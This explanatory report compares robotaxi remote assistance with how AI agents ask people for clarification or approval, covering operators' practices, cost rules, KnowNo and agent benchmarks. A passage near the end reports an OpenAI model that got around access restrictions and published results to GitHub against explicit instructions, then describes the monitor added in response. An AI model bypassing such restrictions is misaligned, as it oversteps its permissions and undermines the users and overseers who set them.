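# Robotaxi Remote Assistance as a Precedent for AI Agents That Ask Humans for Help

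## How a driverless car asks a person for help

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, is a car that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers order it with a phone app, and an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. The ADS consists of sensors, onboard computers, and software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities worldwide at the end of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier.

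The largest American service belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, driving more than four million miles and giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* later put the fleet at more than 3,800.

These cars are Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, the engineering society whose definitions most of the industry uses. At Level 4 the ADS does all the driving, but only within set limits of place, road type and weather, called the operational design domain. Nobody in the car can take over, so when the ADS cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as parked at the kerb.

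Stopping keeps people safe, but it strands the passenger, and somebody has to collect the car. Often the obstacle is something that would hardly slow a human driver, such as cones in a strange pattern or a truck across a narrow street. A few seconds of human judgement can let the trip continue, and the companies that run these vehicles employ people, often hundreds of miles away, to provide it.

### Advising, driving and watching

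Those people can do three different jobs. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle themselves. In continuous monitoring, someone watches one or more vehicles for trouble. If the right-hand lane were closed, a remote assistant might tell the ADS, while a remote driver would steer the car into the left lane.

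The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, made these distinctions in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, led the work on the definitions, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The consortium describes a three-step process in which the vehicle collects sensor data, a trigger (a circumstance the ADS is not designed to handle) leads to a request, and the remote assistant responds.

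Darcyne Foldenauer, the AVSC's director, gave an example in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Road workers have sprayed temporary lane lines that run onto the shoulder, where the vehicle normally may not drive. The ADS detects the conflict and sends its sensor data to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and confirms that the vehicle may use the shoulder. The ADS then follows the painted lines around the roadwork by itself.

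The difference between advising and driving matters most when the connection fails. A vehicle that loses its link to a remote driver has no driver, while one that loses its link to a remote assistant loses only a source of advice, because the ADS is still driving. The AVSC therefore treats remote assistance as not critical to safety, and the assistant has no duty to spot a hazard and step in. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a concern for economies of scale but not for safety. In his view, the danger is a confused vehicle that does not call for help.

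Regulators and standards bodies have not settled on one vocabulary. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, which covers slow vehicles on fixed routes, uses "remote support" for monitoring, assistance and a tightly restricted form of remote driving. A United Nations working group failed to agree on the difference between "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A later proposal, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would define both as support with tactical decisions for an automated driving system (ADS) that is performing the entire driving task. California's new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), include licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according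 to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

### One Waymo request from start to finish

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven developers of automated vehicles questions about their remote staff. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied on 17 February. Readers can follow a single help request using his letter and Waymo's earlier explanation, *Fleet response* (2024). A help request is any message in which a vehicle or an AI system asks a human for information, a choice or permission.

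Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site where an unusual arrangement of cones might mark either a closed lane or a shifted one. The ADS sends a request to confirm which lane the cones close. Until then, no one at Waymo has been watching the car, because the company's remote staff do not monitor vehicles. According to McNamara, the ADS sends such requests when a scene is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. This is a lower threshold than the AVSC's, which is that circumstances exceed the design capabilities of the ADS.

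Waymo's dispatch software then picks a responder, a person who answers help requests, who is free and certified for that type of request. Responders wait in a shared pool and are not assigned to particular cars. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean, while others need a suggested path around an obstacle. Responders pass a separate test for each type, and their accounts open only the tools for the types they are certified to handle.

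The responder sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of the objects that the ADS has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led to the scene. For the cones, the responder simply answers that the lane is closed. In other cases, the responder can ask the car to use a particular lane or draw a proposed path.

While it waits for an answer, the ADS keeps driving and updating its estimate of the scene. If a gap opens or a truck pulls away, it may no longer need the answer. McNamara wrote that the ADS resolves a "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers. When someone does answer, the average time from sending the request to receiving the answer, including any wait in a queue, is "a matter of seconds", and the network accounts for a fraction of a second of that. He did not give a worst-case time.

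The ADS then checks the answer against its sensor data and either uses or rejects it. In a video Waymo published, a responder proposed a route to a car in a narrow street, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross the proposed path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the responder proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. If the ADS finds no safe way forward even with an answer, the car stops. Stopping is its fallback, meaning what a system does when it receives no usable answer. The car may later resume by itself, or Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away.

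Meanwhile, the responder has returned to the pool and Waymo has logged the exchange. In February 2026, the pool had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any moment. Relying on a pool this small assumes that cars will need help at different times. That assumption fails in a surge, when many systems meet the same condition and their help requests arrive together, as happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

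Nearly all of this rests on the company's own description, and some of it is hard to check. The company gives no number for "vast majority." Senator Edward J. Markey's staff complained in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate a help rate, the number of help requests per unit of work, such as a mile or a trip. The claim that the ADS filters out bad advice has at least one known exception. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a responder gave it incorrect information.

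Waymo tells its customers that a car "in autonomous mode" is responsible for its own driving at all times. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objected that a car that asks a person for help is not really in autonomous mode. He accepts that Waymo's staff do not steer the cars, but argues that a car can do all of its own steering and still depend on a person's judgement to complete some trips. Both descriptions can be true of the same car, and its dependence on people determines how many of them a company has to employ.

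### The Event Response Team and the audit

Waymo gives events that need more than a quick answer to its Event Response Team, made up of its most senior remote staff, all of them in the United States. Counting this team, about half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work in the United States and half in two cities in the Philippines. The team responds to collisions, talks to riders and police officers, arranges towing and gathers the data that Waymo must report to regulators. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described a case in Austin in which a police officer at the scene of a shooting needed a Waymo car out of the way. The officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds and, in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute more to switch off the ADS and drive the car to a parking garage.

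The team also has the one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, for a short distance until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. When a car is stuck in a dangerous place, the difference between advising it and driving it becomes small, because the human then chooses the car's movement as well as giving advice.

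TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025. Its auditors reviewed training and daily practice, spent several days at a site, and considered whether the staff's activities counted as remote assistance or as remote driving. Waymo (2025) announced that the programme adhered to the AVSC best practice, and McNamara believed the audit was the first of its kind in the industry. The result is good evidence that Waymo has the procedures it describes. It is weaker evidence about how well they work, because the audit assessed conformity with guidelines from the industry's own consortium rather than how often staff gave correct answers. The audit could not have used the consortium's fuller guidance on staff, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which came out in August 2026.

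### How the other operators do it

The other six companies also answered Markey, in varying detail. Their letters and Waymo's give the following picture.

| Company | What remote staff do | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions, indicate lanes, propose paths | No, apart from the unused 2 mph prompt |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
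| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input in unusual situations | No |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet; assess a scene or suggest a path on request | No |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, send commands such as a short nudge forward | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |

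The designs differ in who drafts the plan. A Waymo car typically sends a question, and the responder supplies the missing fact. A Motional car stops safely, then sends a description of the situation and its own plan. The responder approves the plan or offers an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's system works similarly when a vehicle proposes something outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. At both Motional and May Mobility, an unusual manoeuvre needs the human's approval, and the ADS also checks the road itself before carrying it out.

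Zoox's approach falls between monitoring and assistance. Its staff, called tacticians, watch over the fleet, but the company says they get involved only when the ADS requests help. Waymo separates the two more strictly, as its responders see nothing until a request reaches them. Aurora's design is the strictest of the seven, at least on paper. Its trucks have no remote-control function, and a truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

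Tesla is the exception. Its operators work from a queue of help requests and usually give advice or send discrete commands. When everything else has failed, they may take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla allows this because an operator can move a badly placed car sooner than a field worker can reach it. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, citing the news site Electrek, listed five robotaxi collisions that Tesla had reported to the federal road safety regulator in which a remote operator had taken control. In one, in Austin in January 2026, the car hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the collision rate cannot be calculated.

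*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) sets out a method for making this choice. A developer first describes the operational design domain, then works through the situations a vehicle will meet there, and finally picks the kind of remote support that best complements the ADS. By this reasoning, Tesla's option and Aurora's refusal of it could both be sensible for their respective roads and speeds.

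The seven also operate at very different scales. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, written just after rides with three of the services in San Francisco, noted that Zoox's public rides there started at one storefront and ended at one of about a dozen chosen destinations, while Tesla's Californian cars still had safety drivers. Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026. Its arrangement therefore has the most experience behind it and is the most useful to compare with other machines that ask for help.

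### AI agents that ask

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text in reply to instructions. A chatbot can answer a question about hotels, but an agent can also open a hotel's website, compare the rooms and book one.

Like the car, an agent can reach a point where it needs a person, and it makes two kinds of help requests. It asks a clarifying question to get missing facts or find out what the user wants. For example, if a user tells an agent to email the March invoice to Anna and the address book lists two Annas, the agent asks which one. It makes an approval request to get permission for a specified action. For example, an agent tidying a shared folder asks permission before deleting 400 files it has identified as duplicates.

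An agent's clarifying question resembles the cones example, in that a person can supply the missing fact in seconds and the work continues. Its approval request most closely resembles the practice at Motional and May Mobility, but authority works differently there. All seven driving companies say the ADS makes the final decision on whether to carry out a suggestion. It can do this because its sensors detect things the responder may have missed, such as a cyclist. An agent that gets permission to delete files may have nothing comparable to check the permission against. If the user refuses, that decision is supposed to be final, whatever the agent's own estimate of the risk.

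The two systems also differ in who responds. A vehicle's request goes to a trained staff member on shift who has passed a test on that type of request. An agent's request usually goes to the user who set the task, or to a colleague who reviews the agent's work, and that person may be in a meeting or asleep. The unit of work is less obvious for agents too. A taxi company can count help requests per mile, but an agent's help rate might be per step, per task or per hour, and the figure is meaningless without the unit.

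So remote assistance for driverless cars is only a partial precedent for AI agents. Whether it carries over has to be judged separately for what triggers a request, what the human is asked, who decides, how often requests come, how many responders they require, and what happens when requests surge or nobody replies.

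## How a system decides that it needs to ask

Even a successful help request takes up a responder's time and may delay the task. If the system acts alone, it may make a mistake that a person would have prevented. A system should ask when the expected loss from acting alone (the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause) exceeds the loss from asking plus the expected loss from a wrong human answer.

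### A worked example

Suppose a mistake costs $100, asking costs $2, and the responder gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. Asking then costs $3 on average, which is $2 for the question plus $1 for the responder's errors. Acting alone costs, on average, $100 times the system's own chance of error. The two are equal when that chance is 3%, so the system should ask when its chance of error is higher than that and act alone when it is lower.

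Now suppose waiting does more harm, perhaps because the car is blocking a tram line, and asking costs 20. The total becomes 21 and the threshold rises to 21%. A car with a 15% chance of being wrong should now act without asking, although it should have asked in the first case.

The system should ask when p > c/L + h, where p is its own chance of error, c the cost of asking, L the cost of a mistake and h the responder's error rate. If a mistake costs 10,000 and a question still costs 2, the threshold falls to 1.02%. Increasing L further hardly lowers the threshold, because the responder's 1% error rate remains. By this rule, a system that makes fewer errors than its responders has no reason to ask them, however much is at stake.

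That conclusion changes if the system can check the answers it gets. A Waymo car can reject bad advice, so some wrong answers do no harm, which lowers h in practice. The car also keeps driving while it waits, which keeps c low. Both lower the threshold for asking, which fits McNamara's account of cars that ask even when they could confidently proceed. An agent that stops work until its user returns has a higher c and often has nothing to check the answer against, so it should ask less readily than the car at the same level of doubt.

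An operator can estimate c and h from its records of past requests. Estimating p is harder, because the system needs a value for the current case before anyone knows the right answer.

### Rejecting, interrupting and deferring

A version of this rule goes back to 1970, when Chow studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, that could also decline to answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the resulting approach, in which declining carries a fixed penalty c, a mistake carries a penalty of 1, and the program should answer only if it is at least 1 − c confident. In the worked example, c would be 0.02, so the program would need to be at least 98% confident. This is the same as the rule above when the responder never errs.

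*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to office software that offers help its user has not requested. Its test system, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then left the user alone, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

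Horvitz gave a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of acting or not acting and the user wanting or not wanting the service. The threshold is the probability of the user wanting the service at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. Suppose that acting when the user wants help and doing nothing when the user does not are both worth 1, failing to help a user who wants it is worth 0.4, and opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0.7. Acting needlessly then loses 0.3 and failing to act loses 0.6, so the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. Above that threshold, LookOut should act even if the user probably doesn't want help, because an unwanted calendar window is easy to close. An agent that sends an email to the wrong person cannot undo it so easily, so its threshold for acting should be much higher.

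Horvitz also argued that the cost of an interruption depends on what the user is doing, so a system should consider waiting for a less distracting moment. Robotaxi companies largely avoid this problem by paying people to be available. When the person answering an agent's questions is also its user, c can change from minute to minute.

Mozannar and Sontag dropped the assumption that every request has the same cost. Their method, learning to defer, trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. The training data include the expert's past decisions. In the simplest version, where only errors count, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If a question also has a cost, the classifier's chance of error must exceed the expert's by that amount, as in the worked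 example. Unlike in that example, p, h and c can all vary from case to case. A remote assistant might be excellent at reading cones but poor at judging distances on dim video. If the system used a single average error rate for the assistant, it would ask too few questions about cones and too many about distances.

They also showed why the classifier and rejector should be trained together. In their example, the expert always gets a large group of cases right, and a simple classifier could handle a smaller group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on both. When trained with the rejector, it leaves the large group to the expert and specialises in the smaller one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how later researchers extended the approach to several experts with different strengths. Waymo's dispatch software must solve a similar problem when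 it matches a request with a responder certified to answer it.

All of this works best with a fixed list of possible answers and a record of which were right. An agent's next step could be almost anything, so its chance of error is harder to define.

### KnowNo, step by step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by turning the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. Its system, KnowNo, controls robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In the main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

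KnowNo gives a language model a text description of the scene and the instruction, and the model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here", then asks the model to pick the correct letter and records the probability it gives to each one. These probabilities are a rough measure of confidence and may be badly wrong. For example, a model can give 90% to options that are right only 60% of the time.

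KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a system's past performance to decide how many options it must keep. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios, labelled the right option in each, and noted the probability the model gave it. To aim for an 85% success rate, they rank the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st as the threshold. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is at least that high.

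If the threshold is 0.20 and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and less than 0.10 to everything else, two options remain, so the robot asks the person which bowl to use. If there is only a plastic bowl and the model gives it 0.92, one option remains and the robot acts. KnowNo asks whenever more than one option scores above the threshold, which is set using its past errors.

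The number 341 was chosen to give the right option at least an 85% chance of staying on the list. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the 400 examples, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The right option stays on the list if that probability falls in the first 341 places, which has a chance of 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues then made the threshold slightly stricter, to be 99% sure that their particular 400 examples had not produced a threshold that falls short of 85%.

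Tasks with several steps need an adjustment because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. For each example task, the researchers calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, so that a single threshold covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot completes at least a chosen share of tasks, counting those in which it asks for help. The guarantee holds however poor the model's confidence scores are, because the robot asks more often when they are poor. The researchers tested this by replacing their main model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, above the target of 85%, while the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

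The guarantee is an average over many scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85% target by succeeding on nearly all the common tasks and failing on most of the rare ones. The target also allows the robot to fail 15% of the time, and it may do so without asking for help, because the right option can drop off its list and leave a single wrong one.

The guarantee's main assumption is that new scenarios come independently from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so it would not cover a robotaxi calibrated on ordinary evenings during a citywide blackout. The guarantee also requires that the person always answers correctly (h = 0 in the cost rule), that the text describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can carry out the step it selects. Ren and colleagues list these three requirements as limitations. The third mattered in their kitchen tests, where the robot with KnowNo chose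 a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

KnowNo also asked for help often. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, it requested help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a set total, needed help at 72% of steps for about the same success rate. KnowNo was more efficient than competing methods, but a robotaxi service that needed a person in nine trips out of ten would gain little from having no driver.

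Calibration would be harder still for a general-purpose agent. Someone would have to gather hundreds of tasks that resembled future ones and find out what each user had really wanted. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones, but those scenes came from a few known settings. A general-purpose agent's tasks may be as different as drafting a contract and repairing a database.

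More recent work has therefore also tried training models to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instructions alone led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to be useful. Its method, CIGAsk, gives a model two rewards during training. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as judged by a separate, fixed model. The other depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so that the model learns when to ask as well as how. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to write clarifying questions for software tasks. It matched GPT-5's performance while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Unlike KnowNo's calibration, neither method fixes an error rate in advance.

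### Written rules and measured doubt

KnowNo's system asks for help based on a number it calculates to measure its own uncertainty. Engineers can instead specify in advance which circumstances call for a request. May Mobility's approval requirement works this way, and Interiano says Aurora's trucks send "triggers" in "certain scenarios". Waymo's requests about ambiguous scenes suggest that its cars rely on some measure of doubt instead. A company can use both approaches. For example, a car may ask about an unfamiliar layout of cones because it is uncertain, and about something else because a fixed rule requires it.

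A written trigger is easy to test, and it works even when the system's confidence is misplaced. If an agent must ask before deleting more than ten files, it will ask before deleting an eleventh, however sure it is. But engineers can only write triggers for situations they have thought of, and a rule that ignores confidence produces many needless questions. It can also cause a whole fleet to request help at once, as Waymo's vehicles did when they asked responders to confirm dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout.

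A system that decides when to ask by measuring its own uncertainty can ask for help in situations that nobody listed in advance, if its uncertainty rises when it is likely to be wrong. One test of this for a language-model agent is whether it notices that its instructions are incomplete.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this with software repairs. It used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. Human annotators had judged these reports complete enough to work from. A language model then rewrote each report as a short summary, removing details such as error messages. Agents received either the full or the shortened version, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told them they could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told them to check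 that they had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strong one told them that asking questions was critical to success.

For each model, the table gives the percentage of shortened reports on which the agent did not ask ("missed") and the percentage of full reports on which it did ("needless"). Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only the first three turns of each run, because agents that did not ask early rarely recovered.

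| Model | Neutral: missed / needless | Moderate: missed / needless | Strong: missed / needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Encouraging most models to ask changed how often they asked but didn't make them much better at telling complete reports from incomplete ones. Llama went from asking about roughly half the reports to asking about nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception. Under the strong instruction, it asked about fewer complete reports, missed fewer incomplete ones, and classified 89% of reports correctly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although its repair skills were close to Claude Sonnet 4's.

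The overall percentage of correct decisions can mislead, because asking unnecessarily and failing to ask do different amounts of harm. Take 100 full and 100 shortened reports, with a penalty of 2 for each question and 100 for each missed question. Under the moderate instruction, Llama would ask 186 questions and miss 9, for a total penalty of 1,272. Under the neutral one, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask only 64 and miss 44, for a total of 4,528, even though it was right 74% of the time and Llama 47%. If the penalty for each question is 20, the totals are much closer, at 4,620 and 5,680. This calculation favors Llama because it assumes that every question gets a useful answer, and Llama's questions tended to be too general to draw out much information. Still, an agent that asks too much can be the better one when the penalty for each question is small.

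Agents did better when the researchers required them to ask. A simulated user, played by a language model that had the full report, answered their questions, and some agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened tasks than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The shortened reports also contained fewer technical details than vague reports written by real people, so their gaps should have been easier to notice, which makes the agents' failure to ask more worrying.

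The models in that study are now old, but newer ones had not solved the problem by 2026. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work. The agents had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 first did so 43% of the way through the run on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through. By then an agent may have built a lot of work on a wrong guess, whereas a robotaxi asks about the cones when it meets them.

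These tasks came from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks in a controlled way. One of its experiments varies the agent's assumed cost of asking, which is c in the cost rule. The benchmark also records the improvement per question, which is a better measure of help requests than the number of questions alone.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these experiments. It adapted 48 computer tasks and ran them with five models and four harnesses, the software around a model that manages its tools and the information it sees. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. The experiment ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

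The agents rarely asked. With three of the harnesses (the software around the model), an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on the six incomplete versions contained a clarifying question or request for permission. With the fourth, NullClaw, the average was 26.6%. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a company that wants an agent to ask at the right times has to work on the harness as well as the model.

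The type of missing information mattered even more. Agents finished 77.0% of tasks when the instructions were complete, but only 13.8% when the goal was missing, a failure that a user would at least notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% of tasks but broke the intended rules in every finished run.

That last result is partly a product of the design. Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that the instructions left out, and an agent can't be sure of following a rule it hasn't seen. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because the agents saw a restriction, though its scope was unclear. In one scheduling task, the instructions banned clearly secret material but presented tools for reading user profiles as resources for the job. Agents finished 72.3% of the tasks with ambiguous constraints, but only 33.7% of runs finished within the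 rules. The researchers estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised the 33.7% to only 36.8%, because the agents asked so few questions about what they were allowed to do.

### Not knowing and not being allowed

An agent may need to ask because it lacks a fact or because it lacks permission. The agent with two Annas in its address book only needs to work out which one the user means. The agent with the 400 duplicate files may be certain they are duplicates, but the files belong to the user, so it should still ask before deleting them unless the user has already authorised it.

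The cost rule handles the first case well and the second badly. Under this rule, an agent with no chance of error never asks, however large L is. But acting without permission does harm even when the action turns out well, because it takes a decision away from the person entitled to make it. Authorisation therefore needs its own rule, which is to ask before any action outside the granted permissions, at any level of confidence. The cost rule is useful again when the permissions are vague and the agent has to estimate what they cover, such as whether "tidy this folder" includes deleting things.

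Driverless cars mix the two reasons less often, because traffic law and company policy settle most questions of permission before the trip. May Mobility is a partial exception, because its vehicles may have to ask permission for a manoeuvre even when they rate it as very likely safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that acted without permission. During an evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, got around restrictions meant to block outside access, and published its result.

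Two sets of instructions conflicted, and asking which one applied would have been reasonable. But there was little uncertainty, because the user's instruction was explicit and the restrictions supported it. The model might not have stopped even with a more accurate estimate of its own error rate. It needed to treat a blocked route as a limit on its authority, and either return to the user or leave the result in Slack.

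Earlier models had stopped in such situations and gone back to the user. According to OpenAI, they were less persistent and had not found a way around the restrictions. Their good behaviour was partly a side effect of limited ability, so a more capable model could lose it without anyone intending the change. The same could happen to any system that asks for help only when it gets stuck. As cars and agents get better at finding a way through, they ask less often, even in some situations where a person ought to decide.

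The company also traced some of the unwanted behaviour to its models forgetting instructions, which happened more over long runs. It paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session and alert the user. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. This is the developer's account of its own model, and it tested the monitor on only a few replayed cases.

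The monitor takes the decision to ask away from the agent. Approval systems usually check one action at a time, and OpenAI found that a series of acceptable steps could add up to something that no one would have approved. No single step would then trigger an approval request, but a separate system that checks the whole sequence can still detect the problem and bring in the user.

### Why a confidently mistaken system never asks

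A system has no access to the true value of p, so it compares its threshold with an estimate. Suppose the true chance of error in the worked example is 10%, but the system estimates it at 1%. The system acts without asking because its estimate is below the 3% threshold, even though the true chance is more than three times that threshold. Skilled and quick responders cannot help in this case because they never receive a request.

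The danger that Koopman described for vehicles appears in language models too. Li and colleagues found that models given an incomplete query often settle on one interpretation and answer confidently and wrongly. Such a model gives weight to only one reading, so it has no reason to ask. Training that rewards finishing a task more than asking about it can make this worse.

Qwen 3 Coder's results suggest that more encouragement to ask does little for a model in this state. Conformal prediction helps more because it uses the system's record of confident mistakes. If the model often gave the right option a low probability in the calibration examples, KnowNo lowers its threshold, so it keeps more options and asks more often. This limits how often the silent error occurs, but only in situations like those in the calibration set, and some errors remain even there.

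A system that is confidently wrong does not ask for help, so these mistakes do not appear in records of help requests. A company that reviews only those records can learn how well its responders answered, but not when its cars or agents should have asked and did not. To find those cases, it has to check a sample of the decisions the system made alone, or rely on triggers that do not depend on the system's confidence, such as a fixed rule or a separate monitor.

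## What the human is asked: narrow driving questions and open-ended agent questions

The cost rule treats the cost of asking as a single number, but that number depends heavily on the question. A remote assistant can tell a car in a few seconds which lane the cones close. A manager whose agent asks which supplier to choose may need ten minutes to work out what the agent has already done and what the choice involves.

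### What driverless cars ask

Driverless vehicles draw on a small catalogue of requests. These are the main types that the operators have described.

| Request | What the responder supplies |
|---|---|
| Is the cabin occupied, or dirty? | Yes or no |
| Which lane do these cones close? | The lane |
| Is this traffic signal dark, and may the car proceed? | Confirmation |
| Has there been a collision? | Confirmation, though the car should pull over without it |
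| How can the car get past this obstacle? | A lane to use or a suggested path |
| May the vehicle carry out this plan? | Approval or an alternative |

The last type comes from Motional and May Mobility, and the others from Waymo. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but may ask a responder to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* quotes a company statement that the questions are often multiple choice.

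A fixed catalogue makes the work easy to teach and measure. McNamara wrote that trainees practise on playbacks of real events, and that Waymo measures its responders by correctness and handling time. Some companies also keep the replies short. Tesla's operators, for example, can unlock a car's doors, reboot a system or change the destination with a single command.

The mix of questions also changes as the vehicles improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped a vehicle get around an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026, after the company had improved its vehicles' lane changes and other avoidance skills, the share was about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so the total may not have fallen. But a company can make a common type of question a small share of the total, partly by using the humans' answers as training data, as Motional says it does.

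### Five properties of a cheap question

The question about the cones is easy to handle because it has few possible answers, the context is visible at a glance, any trained person can answer it, events soon show whether the answer was right, and a wrong answer affects one car in one place. A request for a path around an obstacle has all of these properties except the first, since a responder could draw countless paths. The ADS checks the path before following it.

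Some agent questions also have few possible answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a user whose two coding agents are both waiting for an answer. One is writing a report on daily sales and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of the day. The other is building an online checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The user could answer either question in a few words.

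A narrow question can still get an unhelpful answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking, because it could see the year on the website and the users could not.

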